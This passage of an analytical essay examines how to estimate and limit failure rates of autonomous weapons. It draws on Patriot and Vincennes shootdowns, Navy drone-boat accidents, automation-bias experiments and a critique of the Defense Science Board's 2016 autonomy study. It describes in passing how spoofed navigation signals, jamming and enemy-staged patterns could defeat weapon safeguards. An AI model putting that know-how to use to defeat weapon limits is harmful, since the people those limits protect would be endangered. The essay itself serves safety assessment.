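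The real number of chances for error was probably much larger than 41,000. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, and the task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have caused two or three false alarms.

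The number of threats is also open to dispute. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who counted 23 Iraqi missile launches in the Army's report. Using 23 missiles instead of nine raises the share of real alarms in the middle row from 18 to 36 per cent, but most alarms are still false.

The two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,500 sorties. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700. The software's own error rate may have been much higher, since crews could hold their fire when they doubted a label.

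### When a clean record stops counting

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the probability of failure stays the same, and that the weapon will face the same mix of conditions in service as in the trials.

Trials are not independent when testers repeat nearly the same one. If they send a boat across the same calm bay 3,000 times, they learn a great deal about that bay, but they may learn only as much about the open sea as they would from a few dozen independent trials.

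Updates change the probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make software worse by any amount, and that testers can rule this out only by running the new version for a long time. A developer who releases a new version every month and runs 100 trials a day has 3,000 trials of each version, so these trials alone can never support a claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. The developer can reasonably keep counting a year of evidence about targeting after a change to a map display if the two are separate enough to show that one cannot affect the other.

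A system that keeps learning in service changes even when no new version is released, so its probability of failure may change too. Butler and Finelli note that if this probability varies over time, testers would have to measure it at every point of interest, which takes even more testing than measuring a constant rate. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the software before the trials and deploying exactly that version, but they lose whatever the system would have learned in service.

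A system's risk of failure can depend more on conditions outside its operating envelope than on all the evidence from inside it. Engineers can overload a bridge in a test and infer that it will hold under normal traffic, but software has no general equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events, and surviving a hard combination doesn't show that it will survive an easier one. The situation can also change after launch, for example if a ceasefire begins or civilians move into the area. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), includes such changes among the causes of failure.

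Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure inside the envelope) + P(being outside it).

If 3,000 trials without a failure put the chance of failure in tested conditions below 0.001, but 2 per cent of missions will take place in untested conditions where any of them might fail, the upper bound on the chance of failure per mission is 0.021, or about 1 in 48. Further trials in the tested conditions would hardly change it.

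The likelihood of a failure is harder to estimate when an enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose a certain pattern makes a weapon attack the wrong object, and the pattern occurs in one scene in a million. The chance of meeting it even once in 3,000 random trials is 0.3 per cent, but an enemy who has discovered it can show it to the weapon every time.

### What tests of drone boats have revealed

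Even a few live trials can help show how a system fails. Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats in 2025. In July, one boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

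A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. If the source is right, testing each company's product separately could have missed the communication problem. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software.

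Estimating a failure rate from these accidents requires knowing how many runs the Navy made. Two failures in 100 runs would put the 95 per cent upper bound at about 1 in 16, while two in 10,000 would put it at about 1 in 1,600. An assessor should ask for the number of runs first.

The successes of 2026 are also weak evidence of reliability. On 17 July a BlackSea boat carrying explosives struck a decommissioned warship in an exercise off Hawaii, and The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that it worked as designed. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate after one success. A boat that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a single trial. Operators can also steer these boats by hand, according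 to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), so the hit may show little about the software that steers them autonomously.

Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) reports a stronger claim about a larger vessel, Sea Hunter. Its maker said it had operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles during the same exercise. If no failure occurred in that distance, the bound is about one failure per 670 nautical miles. But "operated autonomously" doesn't necessarily mean nothing failed.

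### Going beyond live trials

Since nobody can run three million live trials, assessors need other sources of evidence. The main ones find different problems.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Does it give a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare combinations of modelled conditions | Anything the modellers left out | Yes, for the simulated world |
| Fault tree | Combinations of faults that lead to a known accident | Accidents and causes nobody listed | Yes, if the inputs are known |
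| Control-structure analysis | Unsafe orders and missing feedback, even when no part breaks | Links missing from the diagram | No |
| Red team | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Attacks beyond the team's skill, time or access | No |
| Near-miss records | Problems that occur in real use | Failures that give no warning, and events nobody reports | Partly |

**Simulation** is the closest substitute for trials. If a simulated engagement takes one second, a thousand computers can run three million of them in under an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument almost 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made such testing feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the software that feeds in the test cases and on the "oracle", the program or person that judges whether each result was correct. If the oracle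 catches only half of the failures, three million clean runs support a claim of 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in a million. The more serious problem is that nobody can calculate how far the simulated world differs from the real one. For example, a simulator whose makers never thought about the date line would not have revealed the fault in the F-22.

**A fault tree** starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Analysts join causes with "and" if the accident requires all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. In a simple tree, shooting down a friendly aircraft might require a wrong classification, a failed identification signal and a crew that decides to fire. Multiplying made-up probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50 and 1 in 2 gives 1 in 100,000. This assumes the causes are independent, which they may not be. It also requires a failure probability for the software, which is usually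 what the assessor was trying to find. Even so, the tree shows which safeguards matter most, and testers can measure some of its branches, such as the identification signal, with a few thousand trials.

**Control-structure analysis** treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. The best-known version is STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. For each order, they ask what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when they shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or let it run for too long or too short a time. For the Patriot, they would ask what a crew knows when it orders a launch, and would find that it knows little more than what an icon shows. The method suits accidents in which every part works as designed. But UNIDIR warns that complex systems can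 contain feedback loops that their operators don't know exist, and the diagram will omit any loops that the analysts don't know about.

**Red teams** search directly for the worst case, so they are the best protection against an enemy who deliberately creates the rare situation in which the system fails. A team that finds no weakness may have missed one, so an assessor should ask how long the team had, what it knew about the system and whether it found the flaws planted to test it.

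Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 missions and records 20 in which a boat briefly chose a friendly vessel as its target. The rate of near misses is then about 1 in 500, and 20 events are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. If 1 near miss in 200 would end in an attack, wrong attacks occur on about 1 mission in 100,000. Supporting that rate directly would take 300,000 trials without a wrong attack. The 1 in 200 figure is the weakest part of this estimate because it is probably a guess. Crews may also stop reporting near misses if their commanders punish them for doing so.

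### Reporting a probability that nobody can measure

Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who would rather not put probabilities on design faults, because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Others have used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend civil aviation regulators' practice of certifying software because its makers had followed good procedures, without a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. This seems right for weapons too, since a commander who deploys one without estimating how likely it is to fail still accepts some risk.

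They recommend stating a claim with the confidence that the evidence supports. The same 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,300 with 90 per cent confidence, 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent and 1 in 650 with 99 per cent. If a report gives only the limit or only the confidence level, readers are left to assume the other.

For the imaginary fleet of 2,000 boats, a usable report might read as follows:

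In 3,000 trials of version 4, by day and in moderate seas, no boat attacked the wrong vessel. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of wrong attacks in those conditions is below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 200 a year across the fleet. The developers expect far fewer, based on simulation and design reviews, but no trial confirms this. About 2 per cent of planned missions, or 4,000 a year, fall outside those conditions, and nobody has tested the boats there. The limit of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to these missions or to deliberate deception by an enemy.

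In the worst case, all 4,000 missions in untested conditions would fail. Nobody believes that, but the figure helps in deciding where to test next. Another 300 trials without a failure in the tested conditions would lower the limit for those conditions from about 200 wrong attacks a year to about 180. If the 300 trials were instead run at night and in rough seas, again without a failure, and covered the untested conditions well, they would lower the limit for those conditions from 4,000 to 40.

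There may be no trials relevant to the risk of starting a war. An assessor can then give a wide range, label it as judgement and explain what would raise or lower it. The assessor should also check whether the decision changes within that range. If deployment makes sense at a risk of 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 1,000, and the evidence can't distinguish between the two, the report should tell the commander so plainly.

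Assessors can also limit how reliable they assume software to be. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Under the same rule, a weapons developer who claims one failure in a million demands would have to show which safeguards outside the software supply the remaining factor of 100.

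## Choosing limits on the system and checking that they hold

A developer can limit the harm a weapon does when its software fails, even though nobody can prove that the software will never fail. A drone with two missiles, for example, can hit at most two wrong targets, however bad its software is. Most other limits depend on something that can itself fail, such as a radio link, a clock or a person's attention.

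### Estimating the damage before shutdown

When a weapon starts attacking the wrong targets, the damage depends on how fast it attacks and how quickly someone stops it:

wrong engagements = engagement rate × (time to notice + time to stop).

The result can't exceed the number of engagements the weapon has ammunition for. The table applies the formula to two imaginary weapons. A defensive gun can engage a target every five seconds and has ammunition for ten engagements. A loitering drone finds a target every half hour and carries six missiles.

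| Situation | Engagement rate | Time to notice and stop | Rate × time | Wrong engagements, with the ammunition cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, alert crew | 12 a minute | 30 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| Gun, distracted crew | 12 a minute | 2 minutes | 24 | 10 |
| Drone, radio working | 2 an hour | 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drone, no radio for 8 hours | 2 an hour | 8 hours | 16 | 6 |

The 0.5 means an average of one wrong engagement for every two such failures. This figure applies if operators can notice the fault before the first wrong strike, for example from a picture of the target. If they would notice it only from the strike, the assessor should measure time from that strike and add one wrong engagement to the average.

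The two weapons need different limits. Training the alert gun crew to react in 20 seconds instead of 30 would only reduce the wrong engagements from six to four. Making the gun pause after every two engagements until the crew confirms would reduce them to two, but might let a missile through during a heavy attack. For the drone, the main danger is a lost radio link. If the drone stopped attacking after an hour without contact, the worst case would fall from six wrong engagements to about two, or from 600 to about 200 for 100 drones with the same fault.

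These figures are worst cases because the formula assumes that another wrong target is always in range. A gun that misclassifies airliners as missiles, for example, will rarely have ten airliners in range.

### What each limit does and what disables it

| Limit | Failure it limits | What can disable it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | A run of wrong attacks from one fault | An operator who approves without checking | Slip wrong recommendations into drills |
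| Human supervision with a veto | Wrong attacks after the first few | A weapon that fires faster than people react | Time crews who don't expect a failure |
| Bounds on area | Attacks far from the battle | False navigation signals, or civilians entering the area | Feed the weapon a false position |
| Bounds on time | Attacks after the situation has changed | A wrong clock, or a ceasefire before the deadline | Change the clock during a mission |
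| Bounds on target type | Attacks on other kinds of object | Look-alikes and enemy disguises | Show it harmless objects that resemble targets |
| Bounds on ammunition | The total number of wrong attacks | Reloading, or many weapons failing together | Multiply by the number of weapons in use |
| Self-deactivation | Attacks by lost or forgotten weapons | A failed timer or battery | Leave samples out past their deadline |
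| Off switch | Any failure that someone notices in time | Jamming, or software that ignores the command | Send the command under jamming |

The limit on ammunition is the hardest to defeat because it is physical. Several of the other safeguards may be open to a common-cause failure, because satellite navigation supplies both position and time. A false signal could defeat the area limit, the time limit and the self-deactivation timer together.

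The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had protection against earthquakes, floods and power cuts. Scharre recounts that a single earthquake in 2011 cut off the plant's grid power and sent waves of more than 40 feet over its 30-foot walls. The flooding knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators.

When a weapon loses its radio link, people can lose the ability to approve its attacks, supervise it and switch it off all at once, so the developer has to decide in advance what the weapon does without the link. Scharre distinguishes three settings. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets people have already approved, and defends itself without lethal force, for instance by jamming. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A fail-deadly weapon may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can jam the link, and so can choose when a fail-deadly weapon starts selecting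 its own targets. An assessor should therefore judge a weapon by what it may do without a link, even if its makers expect the link to work nearly all the time.

An off switch is most dependable when somebody can physically reach the weapon. Sailors can cut the power to a gun on their own ship, but remote operators depend on a radio link and on software that a hacker may control. Scharre thinks it would be strange to cut the link to keep hackers out, because malware could still get in during maintenance and the operators would have no way to regain control.

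Crews can also disable a limit. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that the captain had got used to running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed its built-in safeguards, partly because he didn't understand some of the system's automated functions.

Something similar may have happened with the Patriot that shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003. After the loss of the British Tornado, crews kept Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. In Scharre's account, which draws partly on correspondence with Hawley, an operator responded to a false missile track by switching the battery to "ready". The operator did not know, or had forgotten, that the battery was set to fire automatically, and it fired. Central Command's summary, however, describes an order to launch. If Scharre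 is right, the crew removed the limit through a routine action without realising it.

### Taking over from automation

Supervisors have to notice a problem, understand it and act. Reaction-time tests mostly measure how fast they act, but in several well-known accidents understanding the problem took much longer. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they misread what the aircraft was doing until it was too late to recover. At Three Mile Island, operators took eight minutes to find the closed emergency valve, in which time the imaginary gun would have used up its ammunition almost ten times over. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find a second valve, which had stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground control took 17 minutes to find the source of the problem, although the astronauts had heard a bang and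 felt a jolt.

People also stop paying attention when automation usually works. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires a driver ready to take over. In 2016 Tesla's president wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

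American regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. One can't tell whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving without knowing how many miles people drove with it, but the crashes do show that people neglect supervision even when their lives depend on it. Weapon crews have more training than car owners, but they may also watch a screen for months without seeing a failure.

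A person who is already involved can intervene very quickly. Scharre describes an American airman who was steering a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia in 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, he turned the bomb into an empty field. He was steering by hand and could see the target, so he didn't have to work out what a machine was doing. An assessor shouldn't expect the same speed from someone who has spent the night monitoring icons on a screen.

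The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software marks off sectors around friendly aircraft where the guns may not fire, and a person must also approve each engagement. Combining the two is sensible because the software can track aircraft more precisely than a person can, while the person may notice something the software's designers didn't expect. But the operator Scharre quotes says that a person "just presses the button", so it isn't clear how much checking the approval adds.

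### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment on how people treat a machine's advice in a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received randomly right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

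People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident and that more experience corrects this.

These rates probably understate how much people relied on the advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted the respondent's first answer only half the time. The average switching rate across AI and human advice was 23 per cent, so people may have switched in almost half of the cases where the advice contradicted them. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to listen to someone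 else. The experiment measured reliance well, but it is weaker evidence that people relied on the advice too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may be the reason, but the cadets took the test in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, and people had learned a lot about AI in the meantime. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none of those who did was tired or in danger.

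Experienced personnel may even trust software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject an algorithm's advice because it came from an algorithm (algorithm aversion), especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. In a project for the Australian Army Research Centre that used realistic simulations instead of surveys, people did not always consider a support tool's data.

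A reader of Schneier's post objected that people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual. The study mentions reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza, approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, an assessor who watched only the operators would miss the more important decision, because a commander who accepts weak evidence loosens the limit for everyone below.

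Improving the software can also weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations and operators catch 60 per cent of them, so 40 get through. A new version makes only ten, but the operators now trust it and catch just one. Nine mistakes get through, fewer than before but more than the four predicted in a safety case based on the old 60 per cent catch rate.

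These experiments don't give a general rate of automation bias that applies to new weapons. An assessor has to test the people who will use the weapon, with its actual display and under time pressure, and report how often they approve correct and incorrect recommendations. If they approve 98 of 100 correct recommendations and 90 of 100 incorrect ones, they stop only a tenth of the software's mistakes.

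### How Patriot and Aegis crews used automation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army, which favoured the system's judgement when using Patriot, with the Navy, which favoured human judgement when using Aegis. It argues that doctrine, training and certification can lead people to use similar technology in very different ways.

The best-known accidents fit this contrast. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews, and the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the system's wrong label for the aircraft. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending when Aegis had recorded it climbing. Ding cites a *Newsweek* investigation which found that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen for sticky notes.

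Telling the Patriot crew to trust its system less might have saved the Tornado, but Flight 655 might have survived if the *Vincennes* crew had been told to trust its system more. An assessor who tests only for excessive trust could therefore approve a crew that ignores correct warnings.

The contrast can also be overstated. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Ding's evidence supports only the claim that the recorded altitudes were right. If the crew asked about a track number that Aegis had reassigned to another aircraft, they may have trusted the system's answer too much. Better displays might have helped both crews, whether they trusted their systems too much or too little.

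### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Tight coupling requires central control because small problems grow quickly, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both.

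Safety devices can make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island, a valve opened automatically to relieve dangerous pressure, as designed, but then failed to close, and a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons, and the false alarms at North American air defence headquarters illustrate it. Training data caused one in 1979, and less than a year later, in 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another. In the 1980 case, commanders told the president's national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and he was about to tell the president when the commanders realised their mistake. Guarding against the first cause had not removed the others. But people caught both false alarms in time, so the same history can also support a more optimistic view.

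High-reliability researchers, who study organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, are more optimistic. Their examples include the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit experienced crews, constant attention to near misses, and authority that moves to whoever knows most about the problem. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. Scharre quotes an admiral who testified in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 but only one since then, and that SUBSAFE had not certified that submarine. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 between 1963 and 2003.

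That difference is too large to put down to luck, though submarines also improved greatly after 1915. Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents, which suggests that organisation matters even when the technology is broadly similar. Still, submariners live with their machine and will die if it sinks, whereas soldiers might keep an autonomous weapon in a crate until a war starts and then send it where nobody can watch it. One navy might manage to apply SUBSAFE's standards to one autonomous weapon, but Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply them to all such weapons in many countries.

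Ding argues that both theories start too late, after the military has received the system. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, developers fix the requirements, then design, build and test the software in that order. Users see it near the end, when changes are expensive. He argues that this method produces confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and makes known problems hard to fix. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted a climb indicator on Aegis, told Ding that the Navy reviewed the requirements and came back for one meeting of a few hours. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

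The *McCain* collision is good evidence for Ding's theory. Crew members could take over the steering from different parts of the ship, which left them confused about who controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists, and when it surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. But investigators also found that the bridge crew were acutely fatigued and poorly trained on the system, as high-reliability researchers would expect.

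Ding's example of a success is weaker evidence. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software built in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the surge in flights overloaded the software, its developers made several fixes within 12 hours. The example covers 17 days' use of a planning tool, and Ding acknowledges that the method may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control. He compares three accidents under the old method with one success under the new, and does not examine systems built the old way that have worked safely.

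| Theory | What it predicts for autonomous weapons | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Rare failures that nobody foresaw, even with good crews and thorough tests | Decades of heavy use without a serious accident |
| High reliability | Far fewer accidents in units that practise often and report near misses | Equal accident rates in well-run and badly run units |
| Ding's theory | Accidents from problems that users could have pointed out during design | No fewer accidents where users took part early |

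Perrow's theory is the hardest to refute, because it predicts an eventual accident but not its timing, yet it is still useful for choosing limits. An assessor who accepts it will try to loosen the coupling, for instance with pauses between engagements, and will ask whether the worst case under the damage formula is tolerable. If it isn't, Perrow's advice is to redesign the system or give it up. High-reliability methods depend on experienced people who notice trouble and improvise, so they are most promising for a gun with a crew beside it and least promising for a drone without a radio link. For such a drone, design decisions matter more, and the assessor should ask which problems users reported and which of those the developer fixed.

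### Testing the limits under realistic conditions

Drills should begin without warning and include the failures most likely to confuse the crew. Testers should start the clock when a weapon starts to fail and stop it when the last weapon has stopped attacking. The slowest crews matter more than the average. If nine crews stop a faulty gun in 30 seconds and the tenth takes five minutes, the average is under a minute, but the tenth crew's gun will have used up all its ammunition.

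The off switch needs many trials of its own, because 60 successful stops in a row would still be compatible, by the rule of three, with a switch that fails 1 time in 20. Testers should include trials with the radio jammed and with the targeting software already malfunctioning, since operators will need the switch in those conditions.

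## What the Defense Science Board's 2016 study examined and left out

Governments often ask outside experts whether a weapon is worth building. The Defense Science Board (2016) gave the Pentagon such advice in a report with 26 recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the Board had not considered catastrophic failure modes in any depth. The report is public, so readers can check this objection.

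### The charge, the members and the briefers

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, commissioned the study in a memo of 17 November 2014, according to the trade news service Inside Defense. *The Military’s New Year’s Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014) quotes the memo, in which Kendall told the Board to identify the problems that "must be solved to permit greater operational use of autonomy". He evidently assumed that greater use was desirable, but he also wanted the Board to explore the technological and social limits on autonomy and to ask when people have to intervene. The quoted passages don't mention dangerous failures, though it is hard to work out when a person has to intervene without considering what happens if nobody does.

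The study had two chairs and 57 other members. They included employees of Boeing, Lockheed, L-3, Amazon, Google and IBM, university professors, retired generals and admirals, and six people from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Nobody listed an affiliation with an accident-investigation agency, a humanitarian organisation or an arms-control group. The listed affiliations are weak evidence of what the members knew, since 15 of them listed themselves only as private consultants.

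Twenty-five people briefed the Board between February and July 2015. Scharre, whose later work on operational risk deals with catastrophic failures of autonomous military systems, spoke at the first meeting, on 25 and 26 February. Kendall spoke in March, and Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, in July. The Board's report lists the speakers but doesn't record what they said.

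The Board finished gathering information in August 2015. The Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) announced a closed session in Irvine, California, for the last two weeks of that month. Scharre's paper on operational risk came out after this cut-off, in 2016, though the study still cites a few sources from early that year. It also cites an earlier paper by Scharre on robot swarms.

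The Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, although it conceded that this was "difficult to quantify". It urged the Pentagon to act immediately to adopt autonomy faster. In a cover memo quoted by Inside Defense, Kendall wrote that the Pentagon had to make good use of autonomy because adversaries were rapidly developing autonomous systems.

### What the Board wrote about failure

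About 22 of the report's roughly 100 pages deal with trust, engineering, cyber security and testing, so the Defense Science Board did consider failure. It wrote that a decision to deploy an autonomous system must rest partly on trust that its use "will not result in high-regret, unintended consequences". This standard is sensible, but the Board did not define a high-regret outcome or say how confident a commander should be of avoiding one.

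The Board described several ways in which people and machines can fail as a team. A machine may fail to detect that it is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed, for example because someone is feeding it false satellite-navigation signals. People and machines can also pursue different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb to abort the landing. The Board expected something to go wrong with autonomous systems "sooner or later", and wanted people to be able to stop the systems and read a record of their reasoning afterwards.

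The Board also recognized that an enemy could turn a system's useful features against its owner. An enemy might stage misleading situations to "mis-train" a machine that learns from experience, or exploit a fail-safe mode that sends a drone back to base. The Board listed "inappropriate targeting" and self-destruction among the possible results of such tampering.

The Board acknowledged that conventional testing can't cover every input a system might meet, and that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. It recommended running thousands of simulated cases, then using live trials to check that the real system behaves as simulated at the extremes of its performance. This is good practice, but the Board never said how rare a failure the tests should be able to rule out, so a reader can't tell whether thousands of cases are enough.

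The study treats emergent behaviour similarly. Such behaviour arises when many machines following simple rules react to their surroundings and each other. The Board wrote that it would be hard to know in advance whether a swarm's reactions would help or harm a mission, and that testers needed research on how to check this. Yet the study's table of expected advances lists "provably correct emergent behavior" as likely in the near term. An assessor who found both statements in a developer's safety case would want the developer to reconcile them.

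The Board's most useful advice on failure is probably to use red teams at every stage, from the first concept to training and fielding. It warned that developers would not find every weakness before deployment. It also suggested giving each vehicle a separate module that could restore damaged software from clean copies. The copies would differ slightly so that one attack would be less likely to defeat them all.

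### What a search of the text finds

Searching for a few words is a quick way to find where a study deals with catastrophic failure, if it does so at all.

| Search term | Times | Pages | What the passages are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastroph- | 0 | None | None |
| escalat- | 0 | None | None |
| fratricide | 1 | 14 | Enemies who try to defeat autonomous systems, partly by making fratricide more likely |
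| high-regret | 3 | 14, 19, 23 | Bad outcomes in general, often after an enemy attack |
| simultaneous(ly) | 4 | 45, 55, 65, 77 | Parallel programmes, air cover over a wide area, officials working together |
| peril(s) | 4 | ii, 1, 4, 98 | Unspecified dangers of autonomy |

Word counts can mislead because a study may analyse a disaster without calling it a catastrophe, or use the word often without analysing one. A search of the study for "cascad-", for example, finds a large underwater drone that releases smaller ones, not failures that spread. An assessor therefore has to read the passages and also look for each scale of catastrophe under other names.

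The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the *Vincennes* incident would be the natural evidence on mass death from a wrong target. The Board mentions neither, though one of its own task forces had reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It describes air-defence systems that fire automatically unless an operator calls off the engagement. It calls protection an area where the benefits of autonomy "have been well demonstrated", and says that fewer policy issues arise because the missions are largely defensive. The Patriot killed three allied airmen while on a defensive mission in Iraq.

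The Board used air defence as an example of the benefits of autonomy, so it should have counted the Patriot accidents as well. This holds even if the Patriot is not autonomous by the Board's definition, which excludes machines that follow fixed rules and requires a system to choose among courses of action by itself.

The Board came closest to discussing losses across a force in a passage about civilian cars. Hackers had shown that they could take over a Jeep's controls, and the Board asked readers to imagine this happening to hundreds of vehicles at once. It also recalled that in 2011 malware had infected the cockpits from which crews at an American base flew Predator and Reaper drones. Both examples involve malicious software. The Board didn't mention the F-22s that lost their navigation over the Pacific in 2007 with no enemy involved.

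The Board came closest to discussing the risk of war in a list of questions it said it had "grappled with". One was whether autonomous systems, by saving American lives, could leave the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives". This is the concern that such systems could lower the threshold for conflict, though the Board may have meant it as a benefit. The Board did not return to the question.

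Near its start, the report lists capabilities for readers to imagine, including an autonomous system to control a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses". The Board presented this as an opportunity, but it is close to a description of a flash war.

### Whether any recommendation asks for the worst case

None of the 26 recommendations calls for working out the worst outcomes of a failure. The closest are Recommendations 1, 2 and 9, which call for red teams, and Recommendation 5, which calls for simulations to expose vulnerabilities at every stage. A good red team might well discover a catastrophic failure, but the Board defined a red team by "the mindset of an adversary", and such a team could miss failures that no adversary triggers, such as the timing error at Dhahran.

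The Board's cost estimates for its ten demonstration projects, one of them a lethal underwater minefield, add up to about $1.2 billion. It set none of this aside for a study of worst outcomes.

The Board also gave no probability for any failure of a weapon. The only failure rates it compared were those of computer disk drives, which were 39 times more likely to fail if they showed certain warning signs. For one project, it set a goal that software on a surveillance aircraft should have a better than 90 per cent chance of including target information in what it transmits. It set no limit on the software's false detections, which could far outnumber the real ones if targets are rare.

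The Summer Study on Autonomy lists types of consequences, such as collateral damage or inappropriate targeting, but does not estimate how many people a failure could kill or how many units it could disable.

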